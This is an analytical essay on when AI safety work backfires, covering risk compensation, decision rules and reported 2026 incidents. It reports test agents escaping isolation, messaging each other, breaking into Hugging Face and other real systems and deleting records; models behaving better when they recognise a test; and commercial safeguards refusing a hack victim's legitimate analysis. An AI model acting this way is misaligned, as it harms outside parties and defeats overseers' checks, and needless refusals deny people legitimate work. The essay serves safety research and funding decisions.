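The break-even formula can account for this uncertainty. Suppose releasing a system with a visible problem unsolved would add 2 points of risk. If the company would have waited for a solution, solving the problem brings the release forward by six months, which leaves less time to work on hidden problems and adds 0.5 points of risk. The probability of harm is the chance that the company would have waited, and the harm ratio is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25. The work is worth doing unless that chance is above 80 percent. If losing the six months added 2 points instead, the limit would be 50 percent. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for an embarrassing fault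 that a company's lawyers would never allow in a release, and weak for a serious danger that managers understand and might accept.

Another commenter used Carlsmith's case against the argument. Carlsmith was going to work on the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that a poor document would make Anthropic slow down, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as fast and with worse instructions. The commenter also said that problems tend to become easier to solve as they become visible, because researchers can run experiments on them. Someone who leaves a problem as soon as leaders understand it may be leaving just when work on it would be most productive. This seems the most serious reply, because it holds even if some visible problems do delay releases.

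Dai also acknowledges Paul Christiano's reply that progress on hard problems depends on basic solutions. Dai would ask him whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on.

A third commenter pointed out that research on a visible problem needn't solve it. If every defence against attempts to trick a model fails, publishing the failures gives leaders a reason for caution. The password test would also give them a reason for caution if it found something, but would reassure them if it didn't.

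A proposal from Dai and a commenter avoids most of these disputes. In the same follow-up post, Dai suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they stop treating a list of solved problems as permission to go ahead. The leaders in Dai's scenario are falsely reassured because they are right that each listed problem is solved but underestimate how many problems there are.

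### Seat belts and pedestrians

Economists have studied risk compensation for half a century, mostly among drivers. In 1966 the United States introduced its first car safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices in every new car. Sam Peltzman (1975) concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that the rules had not reduced road deaths, although engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased, as would be expected if drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously.

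In the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls trying to work out the benefit of car safety rules by asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without them. The assistant couldn't find any benefit.

Even in this famous result, total deaths across the country did not change, so there was no overall backfire, but harm shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

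Critics attacked Peltzman's data and statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, found the conclusions unwarranted and the theory of driver behaviour unsupported. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that Peltzman chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his equations for deaths over time were unstable. His claims about young drivers also did not match their actual accidents. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the same basic model with richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of compensating behaviour.

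Robertson (1981), in *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States*, instead studied 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he estimated that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars that met the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

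Other economists found that drivers compensated only in part. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found far too little compensation to cancel the devices' benefit. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle Up or Slow Down*, thought it was large enough to matter, although their estimate was imprecise. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most earlier tests had found some compensation, but they used totals for large areas rather than data on individual drivers.

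People are more likely to wear a seat belt where driving is dangerous. An economist who compares belt use with total deaths may therefore find more deaths where more people wear belts, and be misled into concluding that belts make people reckless. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) avoids this problem by using changes in the law. American states introduced seat belt laws at different times, for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous their roads were that year. Using data for 1983 to 1997, Cohen and Einav reproduced some of the earlier findings that drivers compensate for belts by taking more risks. They then showed that the effect on pedestrians and other people outside cars became statistically insignificant once they allowed for the reasons people wear belts.

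They also found that belts save fewer lives than the government thought. Raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official estimate of 5,536. This gap could arise even if nobody drove differently, because cautious drivers are the most likely to obey a seat belt law and may have fewer serious crashes in which a belt could save a life. If compensation explained the whole gap, it would cancel between about half and three-quarters of the expected gain.

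Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Deaths outside cars didn't rise in most of their calculations, but they did in a few, including three of four that gave more weight to populous states and looked at switches from a weaker law to a stronger one.

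Benedettini and Nicita (2011) report contrary evidence from a new driving licence regime that led more people to wear seat belts. For each 1 percent fall in belt offences, deaths and injuries fell by 0.13 percent among people in cars and rose by 0.18 percent among people outside them. The second percentage is larger but applies to a smaller group. In Cohen and Einav's data, the United States had roughly 35,000 deaths inside cars and 5,000 outside them each year. Applied to those totals, the percentages would mean about 46 lives saved and 9 lost, so compensation would cancel a fifth of the gain.

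These studies suggest that drivers cancel between none and perhaps half of a safety gain. In Trammell's example, the developer cancels almost 180 percent of it. The difference makes sense if ordinary drivers have little room to go faster. They might save a few minutes by driving a safer car recklessly, but traffic, speed limits and the police restrict them. Racing drivers have far more to gain from going a little faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety improvements between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

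An AI company that holds back a very profitable model is more like the racing driver than the commuter. It also shares the danger with the public, as a driver does with pedestrians. But nobody has measured how AI developers respond to safety work, and there are far too few of them for the kind of study that settled most of the argument about seat belts. The road evidence is a good reason to doubt that riskier behaviour usually cancels the whole benefit of a safety measure, but it can't show that an AI company would cancel only half.

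### Tests that a model recognises

A model might make a safety test seem more reliable than it is, which a driver can't do with a seat belt. In recent years, developers and outside testers have reported that some models, in the reasoning they write before acting, remark that a situation looks like a test. In some of these cases, the models also behaved better.

Suppose a model would use the stolen password in 4 percent of real office jobs. In the simulated office, it recognises the test three times out of four and doesn't use the password in those runs, so the group will see it use the password in only 1 percent of runs. Running the test more often won't correct this error. After 3,000 runs, the group will have counted about 30 uses instead of 120, and will be very confident that the real rate is about 1 percent.

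This error can occur without the model planning to deceive anyone, since it may have learned from its training data that people expect good behaviour in scenarios of this sort. A model that recognises a test might even behave worse, if it treats the office as a game in which nothing matters, but recognition leads to false reassurance only when the model behaves better.

The group could read the model's written reasoning and count only the runs in which it doesn't mention a test. This would correct the figure if the model always wrote down its suspicions, but nobody can assume that it does. A more realistic office would also help, but it would cause more capabilities spillover.

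A pass from such a test is still evidence, but weaker than it appears. Suppose 30 percent of models are dangerous and safe models always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, only 4 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If it catches only 40 percent, because many models recognise the test, about 20 percent of those that pass are dangerous. A company that believes the test catches 90 percent when it catches 40 is right to lower its estimate of the risk after a pass, but lowers it much too far.

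### Acting on a pass

Whether that mistake does any harm depends on what the company does next. Suppose it acts on every result. When a dangerous model fails, the company fixes it, which removes 1 point of risk. When a safe model passes, the company moves some of its safety staff to more urgent work, which removes 0.05 point. When a dangerous model passes, the company drops the monitoring it had planned, which adds 2 points.

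| Result | Effect on risk, in points | Models out of 100, test unrecognised | Models out of 100, test often recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model fails | −1 | 27 | 12 |
| Safe model passes | −0.05 | 70 | 70 |
| Dangerous model passes | +2 | 3 | 18 |

A false pass does 40 times as much harm as a true pass does good, because the company only learns from a true pass that a safe model is safe, while a false pass leads it to remove a protection it needed. But most of the test's value comes from the failures it reports, so 40 is the wrong harm ratio for the project as a whole. When the gain is averaged over all the test's useful results, the ratio is about 6 if models don't recognise the test, which gives a break-even probability of 14 percent. The probability of harm is only 3 percent, so the test is clearly worth running. If models often recognise the test, the harm ratio is about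 11 and the break-even probability is 9 percent, but the probability of harm is 18 percent. Running the test on a model then adds 0.2 point of risk on average.

If the company ignores the results, all three effects disappear, including the benefits. Otherwise, the balance of good and harm depends on whether the company is readier to act on a pass than on a failure. The test that models often recognise does more good than harm only if the company acts on failures at least 2.7 times as often as on passes. Commercial pressure favours acting on passes, because a pass lets the company release its product, whereas acting on a failure delays the release.

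The funder may find it easier to change that ratio than to change the test. If the company agrees beforehand to keep its monitoring in place whatever the result, a false pass adds no harm, and catching the 12 dangerous models is still a benefit.

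## What the record shows about how often and how badly safety work backfires

To estimate how likely a safety project is to backfire, an evaluator would need a list of comparable projects and a judgment of what would have happened without each of them. Estimating the harm ratio would also require knowing how much good or harm each project did, and the list would have to be long enough to include rare disasters. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for AI safety. The closest substitutes are some accidents during tests in 2026, an experiment on training data, and what people in the field think of their own work.

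### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems when some of the agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 joined the attack. METR cautions that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the transcripts.

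According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had traced the break-in to OpenAI. It reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) cites a later account that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests the agents were trying to pass.

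OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins by Claude models mentioned earlier, which happened in six of 141,006 runs. In the incident that Anthropic considered most serious, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model put a malicious software package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems.

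In a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It also reported that the model in the database incident had deleted records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had an accident while testing other organisations' models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

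### Four accident rates

| What somebody counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: runs with an unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| OpenAI: agents that joined the attack | About 700 of tens of thousands | Roughly 1% to 7% |
| Anthropic: runs with a break-in, first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic: runs with a break-in, all transcripts searched | 7 of 481 million | 0.0000015% |

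The highest rate is more than five million times the lowest, mostly because the denominators differ. UK AISI counted repeated attempts at a hard hacking task. Anthropic's first review covered runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and its second search included a huge amount of material unrelated to hacking. A company could make its accident rate look as low as it liked by searching more harmless transcripts.

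The probability of harm, $q$, applies to a whole project, here a programme of tests, rather than to a single run, so these rates don't measure it. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each ran at least one programme that led to an accident, but a rate of three out of three would be meaningless because they are in the table only because of those accidents. The runs also aren't independent. The 700 agents shared a message board and took part in one attack, four of Anthropic's seven runs hit the same organisation, and the same outside partner built all the tests involved in Anthropic's incidents.

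The counts may also be too low. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic searched only because OpenAI had announced an incident, and its first search missed one. The counts also leave out any incidents at developers that haven't searched.

### Did the tests backfire?

These tests are meant to serve safety. OpenAI runs them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and Anthropic gives the same reason. They also help bring a product to market, since a company can release the model once it finishes its tests. A sceptic could reasonably call them part of the work of building dangerous models rather than an effort to reduce danger. But they resemble the password test closely enough to be relevant.

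The tests did real damage, and these particular break-ins would probably not have occurred without them. Both companies had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

The underlying behaviour would have existed without the July tests. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent leaving a note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and another agent reaching the internet on 26 May. OpenAI links both incidents to the training it was doing at the time. Cancelling the July tests would also have given OpenAI less reason to look for the behaviour.

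In response to the discovery, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened the isolation of its tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first evidence, and later added new checks before release. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators used the same term on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one. The investigator has less to gain than OpenAI from describing the company's accident as a warning to the whole world.

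Break-ins like these hardly affect the probability of catastrophe, so the tests did more good than harm if the warning reduced that risk even slightly, which it probably did. But this outcome depended partly on luck. Schneier thinks the same break-in would have become an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. That crisis could have made cooperation on AI safety harder, even with the same damage to Hugging Face.

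Luck played a part in Anthropic's incidents too. One of its models stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the replays. An estimate of the usual damage based only on the original run would therefore have been too low.

The clearest backfire in these documents is small. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the hack it had suffered, the models' safeguards against hacking blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model that it could run on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. This also kept its secrets in-house. The company said it wasn't arguing against such safeguards.

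Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not show that its models could behave this badly. In July, it first explained the behavior by saying that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that it had been wrong to rely so much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Whether the earlier checks backfired depends on whether they made anyone at Anthropic less careful, which neither report addresses.

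### Teaching models from stories about bad AI

Writing about AI safety might do harm regardless of how people respond to it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including warnings about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. A model might learn from these warnings that AI systems behave like that.

Researchers can test this properly by training otherwise similar models with and without the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did so in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They added synthetic documents about misaligned AI to the training data of some models and documents about well-behaved AI to the data of others, then measured how often each model chose the misaligned response. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate, but those about well-behaved AI lowered it by much more,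 from 45 percent to 9 percent. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant made these differences smaller but did not remove them.

So the harmful text had less effect than the helpful text, even though a rate of 45 percent has slightly more room to rise than to fall. If the harm ratio were the harmful text's effect divided by the helpful text's, it would be well below 1. But a researcher deciding whether to publish a paper on how AI might deceive its overseers can't use that ratio directly, because the paper adds text of the harmful kind and its benefit comes from what people learn from it. A better use of the result is to change what models read, by adding good examples or leaving some warnings out of the training data, so that the researcher could publish with less worry.

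The experiment does not explain the 2026 accidents. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It did find that adding more alignment exercises to a later stage of training reduced such reasoning, which again suggests that helpful training has a substantial effect.

### Asking the researchers

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who work on AI safety, conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them which activity would reduce the risk most and whether it could backfire.

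McLean often phrased the second part as a question about speeding up AI, and many of the people he asked objected to it. They said that all useful safety research can help make AI more capable, and that doing none isn't a serious alternative. Ajeya Cotra, who later took part in METR's investigation, thought work was harmful if it added raw power without improving anyone's understanding or control, but worth doing if it greatly improved either, even if it sped up AI. McLean had worried that general research on how AI works would mostly help developers, but the interviews changed his mind.

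Other answers described specific ways to do harm. Ben Cottier pointed out that regulation could slow careful countries and let reckless ones take the lead. Nora Belrose accepted that publishing AI models openly would make misuse easier, but favoured it because she thought the benefits were larger. Six people favoured interpretability, more than any other direction, but two opposed it. The interviews contain no estimate of how likely any of these projects was to backfire.

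McLean also asked about the field's mistakes. Nine people said the field relied too much on abstract theory, eight said it was insular, and six said it communicated poorly. Five thought it was probably bad that the three big laboratories existed. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported a pause.

Many of these complaints are about wasted effort rather than harm. Ryan Greenblatt said that most of what people in the field do is probably a mistake, but he meant that much of it seemed about three times worse than it could be, and such work could still do some good. Adam Gleave, an insider who runs FAR AI, went further and said that the field "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

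Five of the 17 people criticised the laboratories, but McLean did not raise every subject with everyone, so the other 12 did not necessarily approve of them, and the true share of critics could be 29 percent or higher. He chose people partly for their variety and partly because he could reach them. All of them took the danger of AI seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several of them criticised, was available.

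Later opinions, such as Schmied's 60 percent and Karnofsky's nearly even odds, are not much more precise. Even if we knew whether the whole field had done net harm, we could learn little from that about a typical project. Suppose 99 projects each remove 0.1 point of risk, and one helps to start a new AI company that adds 11.5 points, as the third competitor did in the race model. Together the 100 projects add 1.6 points, so the field does net harm even though only one project increased the risk.

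### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a funder has supported a hundred projects and none has backfired. The funder might conclude that the probability of harm is close to zero. If each project independently does harm with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ of them all avoid it is $(1-q)^n$, where $n$ is now the number of projects. The largest $q$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is

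$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95 percent upper bound. For a hundred clean projects it is just under 3 percent, so the record can't rule out a rate of, say, 2.9 percent. If one of the hundred had backfired, the bound would be about 4.7 percent.

Whether 3 percent is low enough depends on the harm ratio $r$. To show with 95 percent confidence that $q$ is below the break-even probability, the funder needs roughly $3(1+r)$ projects with no backfires, or slightly fewer when $r$ is small.

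| Harm ratio | Break-even probability | Clean projects needed | Needed if 97.3% of projects change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | About 190 |
| 10 | 9% | 32 | About 1,200 |
| 100 | 1% | 302 | About 11,000 |

With the placeholder chance of no effect used in the last column, about three in a hundred projects would change anything, and only those count towards $q$. Even if none of the three did harm, the upper bound on $q$ would be 63 percent, which is too high to be useful. The funder would also have to know which three they were, and that they had helped.

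The same rule applies to test runs. If none of Anthropic's 141,006 runs caused a disaster, the upper bound on the rate is about one disaster in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million more runs would cause about 21 disasters. The clean record doesn't rule out a rate that high, though nobody has reason to think it is that high.

All this assumes that the projects are independent and that future ones will resemble past ones. If a hundred projects depend on the same mistaken belief about how models behave, they may be closer to one observation than to a hundred. Future projects may also involve stronger models. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025, and the earliest break-in it has found dates from January 2026. Someone judging the danger at the end of 2025 would have been relying on tests of weaker models, which had caused no break-ins that are known even today.

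### Small harms and the disaster nobody has seen

A record that contains backfires can be just as misleading about their average size, especially if harms have a fat tail. Suppose a funder has identified 30 backfires, with an average harm of 0.01 point. If the average benefit is 0.1 point, the harm ratio appears to be 0.1 and the break-even probability 91 percent.

By the rule of three, as many as 9.5 percent of backfires could be disasters without one appearing among the 30. If each disaster would do $D$ points of harm, the average harm could be as high as

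$$0.905 \times 0.01 + 0.095 \times D$$

For a disaster of 10 points this is 0.96 point, which makes the harm ratio 9.6 and lowers the break-even probability to 9 percent.

| Harm from the unseen disaster | Lowest break-even probability after 30 small backfires | After 300 small backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | 84% | 90% |
| 1 point | 49% | 83% |
| 10 points | 9% | 48% |
| 90 points | 1% | 10% |

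These figures are the worst cases the record allows, not estimates. A funder who treated them as estimates would reject nearly everything. The table does show that experience helps slowly, since a funder has to see ten times as many backfires to get about the same protection against a disaster ten times as large. Somebody would presumably have stopped the funding long before the funder had seen 300 backfires.

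Near misses are more common than disasters, but in the British tests, taking them into account barely lowers the upper bound on the rate of harm. Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent, and did no known harm in any of them. With only ten such runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that such an attempt does harm is 26 percent. Multiplying 8 percent by 26 percent gives an upper bound of about 2.1 percent per run. Ignoring the near misses and counting 122 runs without harm gives 2.4 percent.

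Near misses are much more useful if someone finds out why they did no harm. An attempt may fail because the target had good security, which is evidence about that target, or because the model made a beginner's mistake, which the next model may not repeat. Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident is a step toward finding out. In the replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

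## Deciding when the right model is unknown

A funder can't tell from the accidents of 2026 or the opinions of researchers which model of harm fits a new safety project. The funder still has to decide, even if it seems equally plausible that a backfire would do as much harm as a success would do good, or nine times as much.

### Average the harm ratios, not the thresholds

With equal credence in the two models, the average harm ratio is 5, so a project breaks even when its probability of harm is 1/6, or about 17 percent. Averaging the two models' break-even probabilities, 50 and 10 percent, gives 30 percent, which is too high. For example, a project with a 20 percent chance of harm has an expected value of $+0.6B$ if the ratio is 1 and $-1.0B$ if the ratio is 9. The average is $-0.2B$, so the funder should turn it down even though its chance of harm is below 30 percent.

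Expected harm rises in proportion to the harm ratio, but the threshold falls more slowly as the ratio grows. It drops by 33 points as the ratio goes from 1 to 5, and by only another 7 points from 5 to 9. Averaging the thresholds therefore gives too little weight to the model with the larger harm.

| Credence in a ratio of 9 rather than 1 | Average ratio | Correct threshold | Average of the two thresholds |
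|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 36% | 46% |
| 25% | 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 5 | 17% | 30% |
| 75% | 7 | 13% | 20% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 11% | 14% |

This shortcut works only if both models have the same probability of harm and the same benefit. Otherwise the funder has to add up the expected benefit and the expected harm across the models and compare the totals. If $w_i$ is the credence in model $i$, the project is worth doing when

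$$\sum_i w_i(1-q_i)B_i > \sum_i w_i\,q_i\,r_i B_i$$

The benefit often differs. In a November 2025 conversation included in *Quotes*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Rob Wiblin that a small number of AI developers might be easier to coordinate and regulate, but would leave a very powerful technology in few hands. Wiblin added that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

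Suppose a policy that limits the number of developers would remove a fifth of that risk if it helps, and add 1 point of risk of a permanent tyranny if it backfires. The benefit is 10 points on the pessimistic view and 0.02 point on the optimistic one, so the harm ratio is either 0.1 or 50. For a funder who gives the two views equal weight, the average benefit is 5.01 points and the harm is 1 point either way, so the correct ratio is 0.2 and the threshold for the probability of harm is 83 percent. Averaging the two ratios instead would give an incorrect ratio of about 25 and a threshold of about 4 percent.

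The funder could also try to find out which model is right. For the project with a 20 percent chance of harm, a funder who learned the ratio in advance would go ahead only if it was 1. Deciding this way is worth $0.3B$ on average, while turning the project down now is worth nothing, so research on the ratio could be worth up to $0.3B$.

### An example project and its expected value

Suppose the group with the password test wants to run it at several more companies. The harm ratio is still equally likely to be 1 or 9, the probability of harm is 12 percent, and the work costs nothing.

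| Result | Probability | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 90% | None |
| Helps | 8.8% | −0.1 point |
| Backfires, harm equal to benefit | 0.6% | +0.1 point |
| Backfires, harm nine times the benefit | 0.6% | +0.9 point |

On average, the project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0028 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.9972 percent, so a funder who maximises expected value should support it. The best argument for maximising expected value is that a funder who only wants catastrophe to be as unlikely as possible has no reason to prefer the higher risk.

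The rule is harder to accept when most of the value comes from rare outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, compares a 99 percent chance of saving 10 lives with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives rather than 9.9, and a one in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives would also have an expected value of 12. Duffy then adds an option with a 3 percent chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1 percent chance of killing 1,800, where both probabilities are uncertain. Its expected value is 18 lives, the highest of all the options, but many people would still hesitate to choose it.

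### Risk aversion about the world or about one's own record

A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher. Sheila can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems rational.

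In Buchak's theory, Sheila starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by $R(p)$ rather than by $p$, the probability of doing at least that well. If $R(p) = p^k$, an even chance of 100 birds is worth $100 \times 0.5^k$ birds. At $k = 1$ this is 50, its expected value. Sheila should choose the safe reserve if $k$ is above about 1.03. At $k = 1.5$, the gamble is worth only about 35 birds to her.

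Whether this kind of risk aversion counts against the example project depends on what the funder is averse to. A funder who wants to avoid the worst states of the world applies the weights to survival and catastrophe. The project raises the chance of survival from 90 to 90.0028 percent, and $R$ always rises with the probability, so the funder should support the project for any $k$.

A funder who dislikes making no difference, or doing harm, applies the weights to the project's own effects, so the 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and the small chance of a large backfire count for more. Once $k$ exceeds about 1.11, the project looks worse than doing nothing. If the funder cares only about catastrophes that the project prevents or causes, rather than changes in their probability, the limit falls to about 1.04. A funder would reject the project even if they were only slightly more cautious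 than Sheila has to be.

Rethink Priorities found a similar split when it compared two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The riskier project has larger effects in expectation, but it is less likely to have any effect, and it is less certain whether its effects would be good or bad. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of value per $1,000, and −5 means worse than −100,000. The units differ between rules, so scores are best compared within each row.

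| Rule | Risky project | Cautious project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 4 |
| Avoid the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 |
| The same, with strong aversion to uncertain probabilities | −4 | 3 |
| Value reductions in risk, with mild aversion to uncertain probabilities | 3 | 4 |
| The same, with strong aversion | −5 | 4 |
| Avoid making no difference or doing harm, with extra weight by rank | −5 | −3 |
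| The same, with extra weight by size of harm | −5 | −2 |

These scores assume effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years, and many of the inputs are guesses. Even so, a little risk aversion is enough to change the answer. Suppose a person would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if that chance were at least 3 percent, although 1 percent would be enough on expected value. Under the rank-based rule, that person should support none of the existential risk projects that Duffy modelled.

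The best argument for caring about the difference one makes oneself is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and that a donor can reasonably want to achieve something. But if a hundred funders each turned down an independent project like the example to avoid the chance of doing harm, they would together give up an expected reduction in risk of 0.28 point.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

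Avoiding the worst states of the world favours the example project only because the example has just two outcomes, survival and catastrophe. Pettigrew divides survival into several futures, including a billion years of great happiness and a billion years of misery. He treats the happy future as being as good as the miserable one is bad, and assumes that the happy one has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million.

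With $k = 1.5$, the miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 in 10 million, and the happy one about 0.3 in 10 million. The miserable future therefore counts almost five times as much as the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction raises the probability of both futures in the same proportion. In Pettigrew's model, a person this risk-averse should rank funding a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity first, doing nothing second, and funding a charity that prevents extinction last.

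Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines a climber who is leading seven others on one rope and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the cautious among them. He doesn't think the most cautious person's preference should always decide the matter, since a government may build nuclear power stations that a few people consider too dangerous.

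He remains agnostic about whether to accept the conclusion or treat it as a sign that something is wrong with the moral theory behind it. At $k = 1.5$ the conclusion reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. It also reverses fairly quickly if both charities spend some of their money on making the surviving futures better, although at $k = 1.7$ the improvement has to be considerably larger. Much AI safety work is meant to improve the surviving futures as well as prevent extinction. The argument is strongest against a project that keeps humanity alive without affecting who controls the future or how they treat others.

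### Avoiding ruin

*Assessment of AI safety agendas* takes a simpler rule from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Leventov writes that to survive, people need to make many bets but limit the "ruin potential" of each. He proposes that anyone who ranks safety projects by scale, neglectedness and solvability should also ask how uncertain it is whether a project will help or harm. His examples of risky work include linking brains to computers and training AI on signals from the brain, which he thinks could lead to systems that pursue the signal instead of what it stands for.

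The best argument for the rule comes from repeated gambles. Suppose a civilisation can take a gamble each year that has a 99 percent chance of increasing everything it values by 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of destroying the civilisation. Each gamble has a positive expected value. If the civilisation gambles every year for a hundred years, the expected gain is about 5,000-fold, but its chance of surviving is only 37 percent.

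A funder judging a single safety project first has to decide what counts as ruin. If ruin means any possible increase in the risk of catastrophe, almost no project is acceptable. If it means adding more than 0.5 point to that risk, the example project fails because it has a 0.6 percent chance of adding 0.9 point, but it passes if the limit is 1 point. A researcher can also easily evade a limit on each project by dividing one that might add 0.9 point into nine that might each add 0.1.

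An investor who fears ruin can keep the money in cash, but the funder has no such safe option. If the funder turns down the example project, the world still faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than if the project had gone ahead. A limit on the risk of ruin makes more sense for projects that create a new risk of catastrophe than for those that slightly change an existing one.

### When the probability is a range

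The funder in the example put the probability of harm at 12 percent, but the evidence might support only a range from 5 to 30 percent. With an average harm ratio of 5, the expected value given an effect would then run from $+0.7B$ to $-0.8B$, crossing zero at the threshold of 17 percent. A common rule for such cases is to prefer one option only if it has the higher expected value at every point in the range. Under this rule, neither funding the project nor declining it is preferred.

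This is different from finding the two options equally good. If they were equal, adding $0.1B$ to the value of the project would make it the better option. Here it only moves the range to between $+0.8B$ and $-0.7B$, so the funder still can't tell which option is better.

Taking the middle of the range makes the decision depend on exactly where the range starts. The middle is 17.5 percent, just over the threshold, so the funder would decline. If the range started at 3 percent instead of 5, the middle would be 16.5 percent and the funder would go ahead. Few people could defend choosing one starting point over the other.

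Anthony DiGiovanni extends this reasoning to nearly everything an impartial altruist might do. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, published in June 2026, he argues in three steps:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
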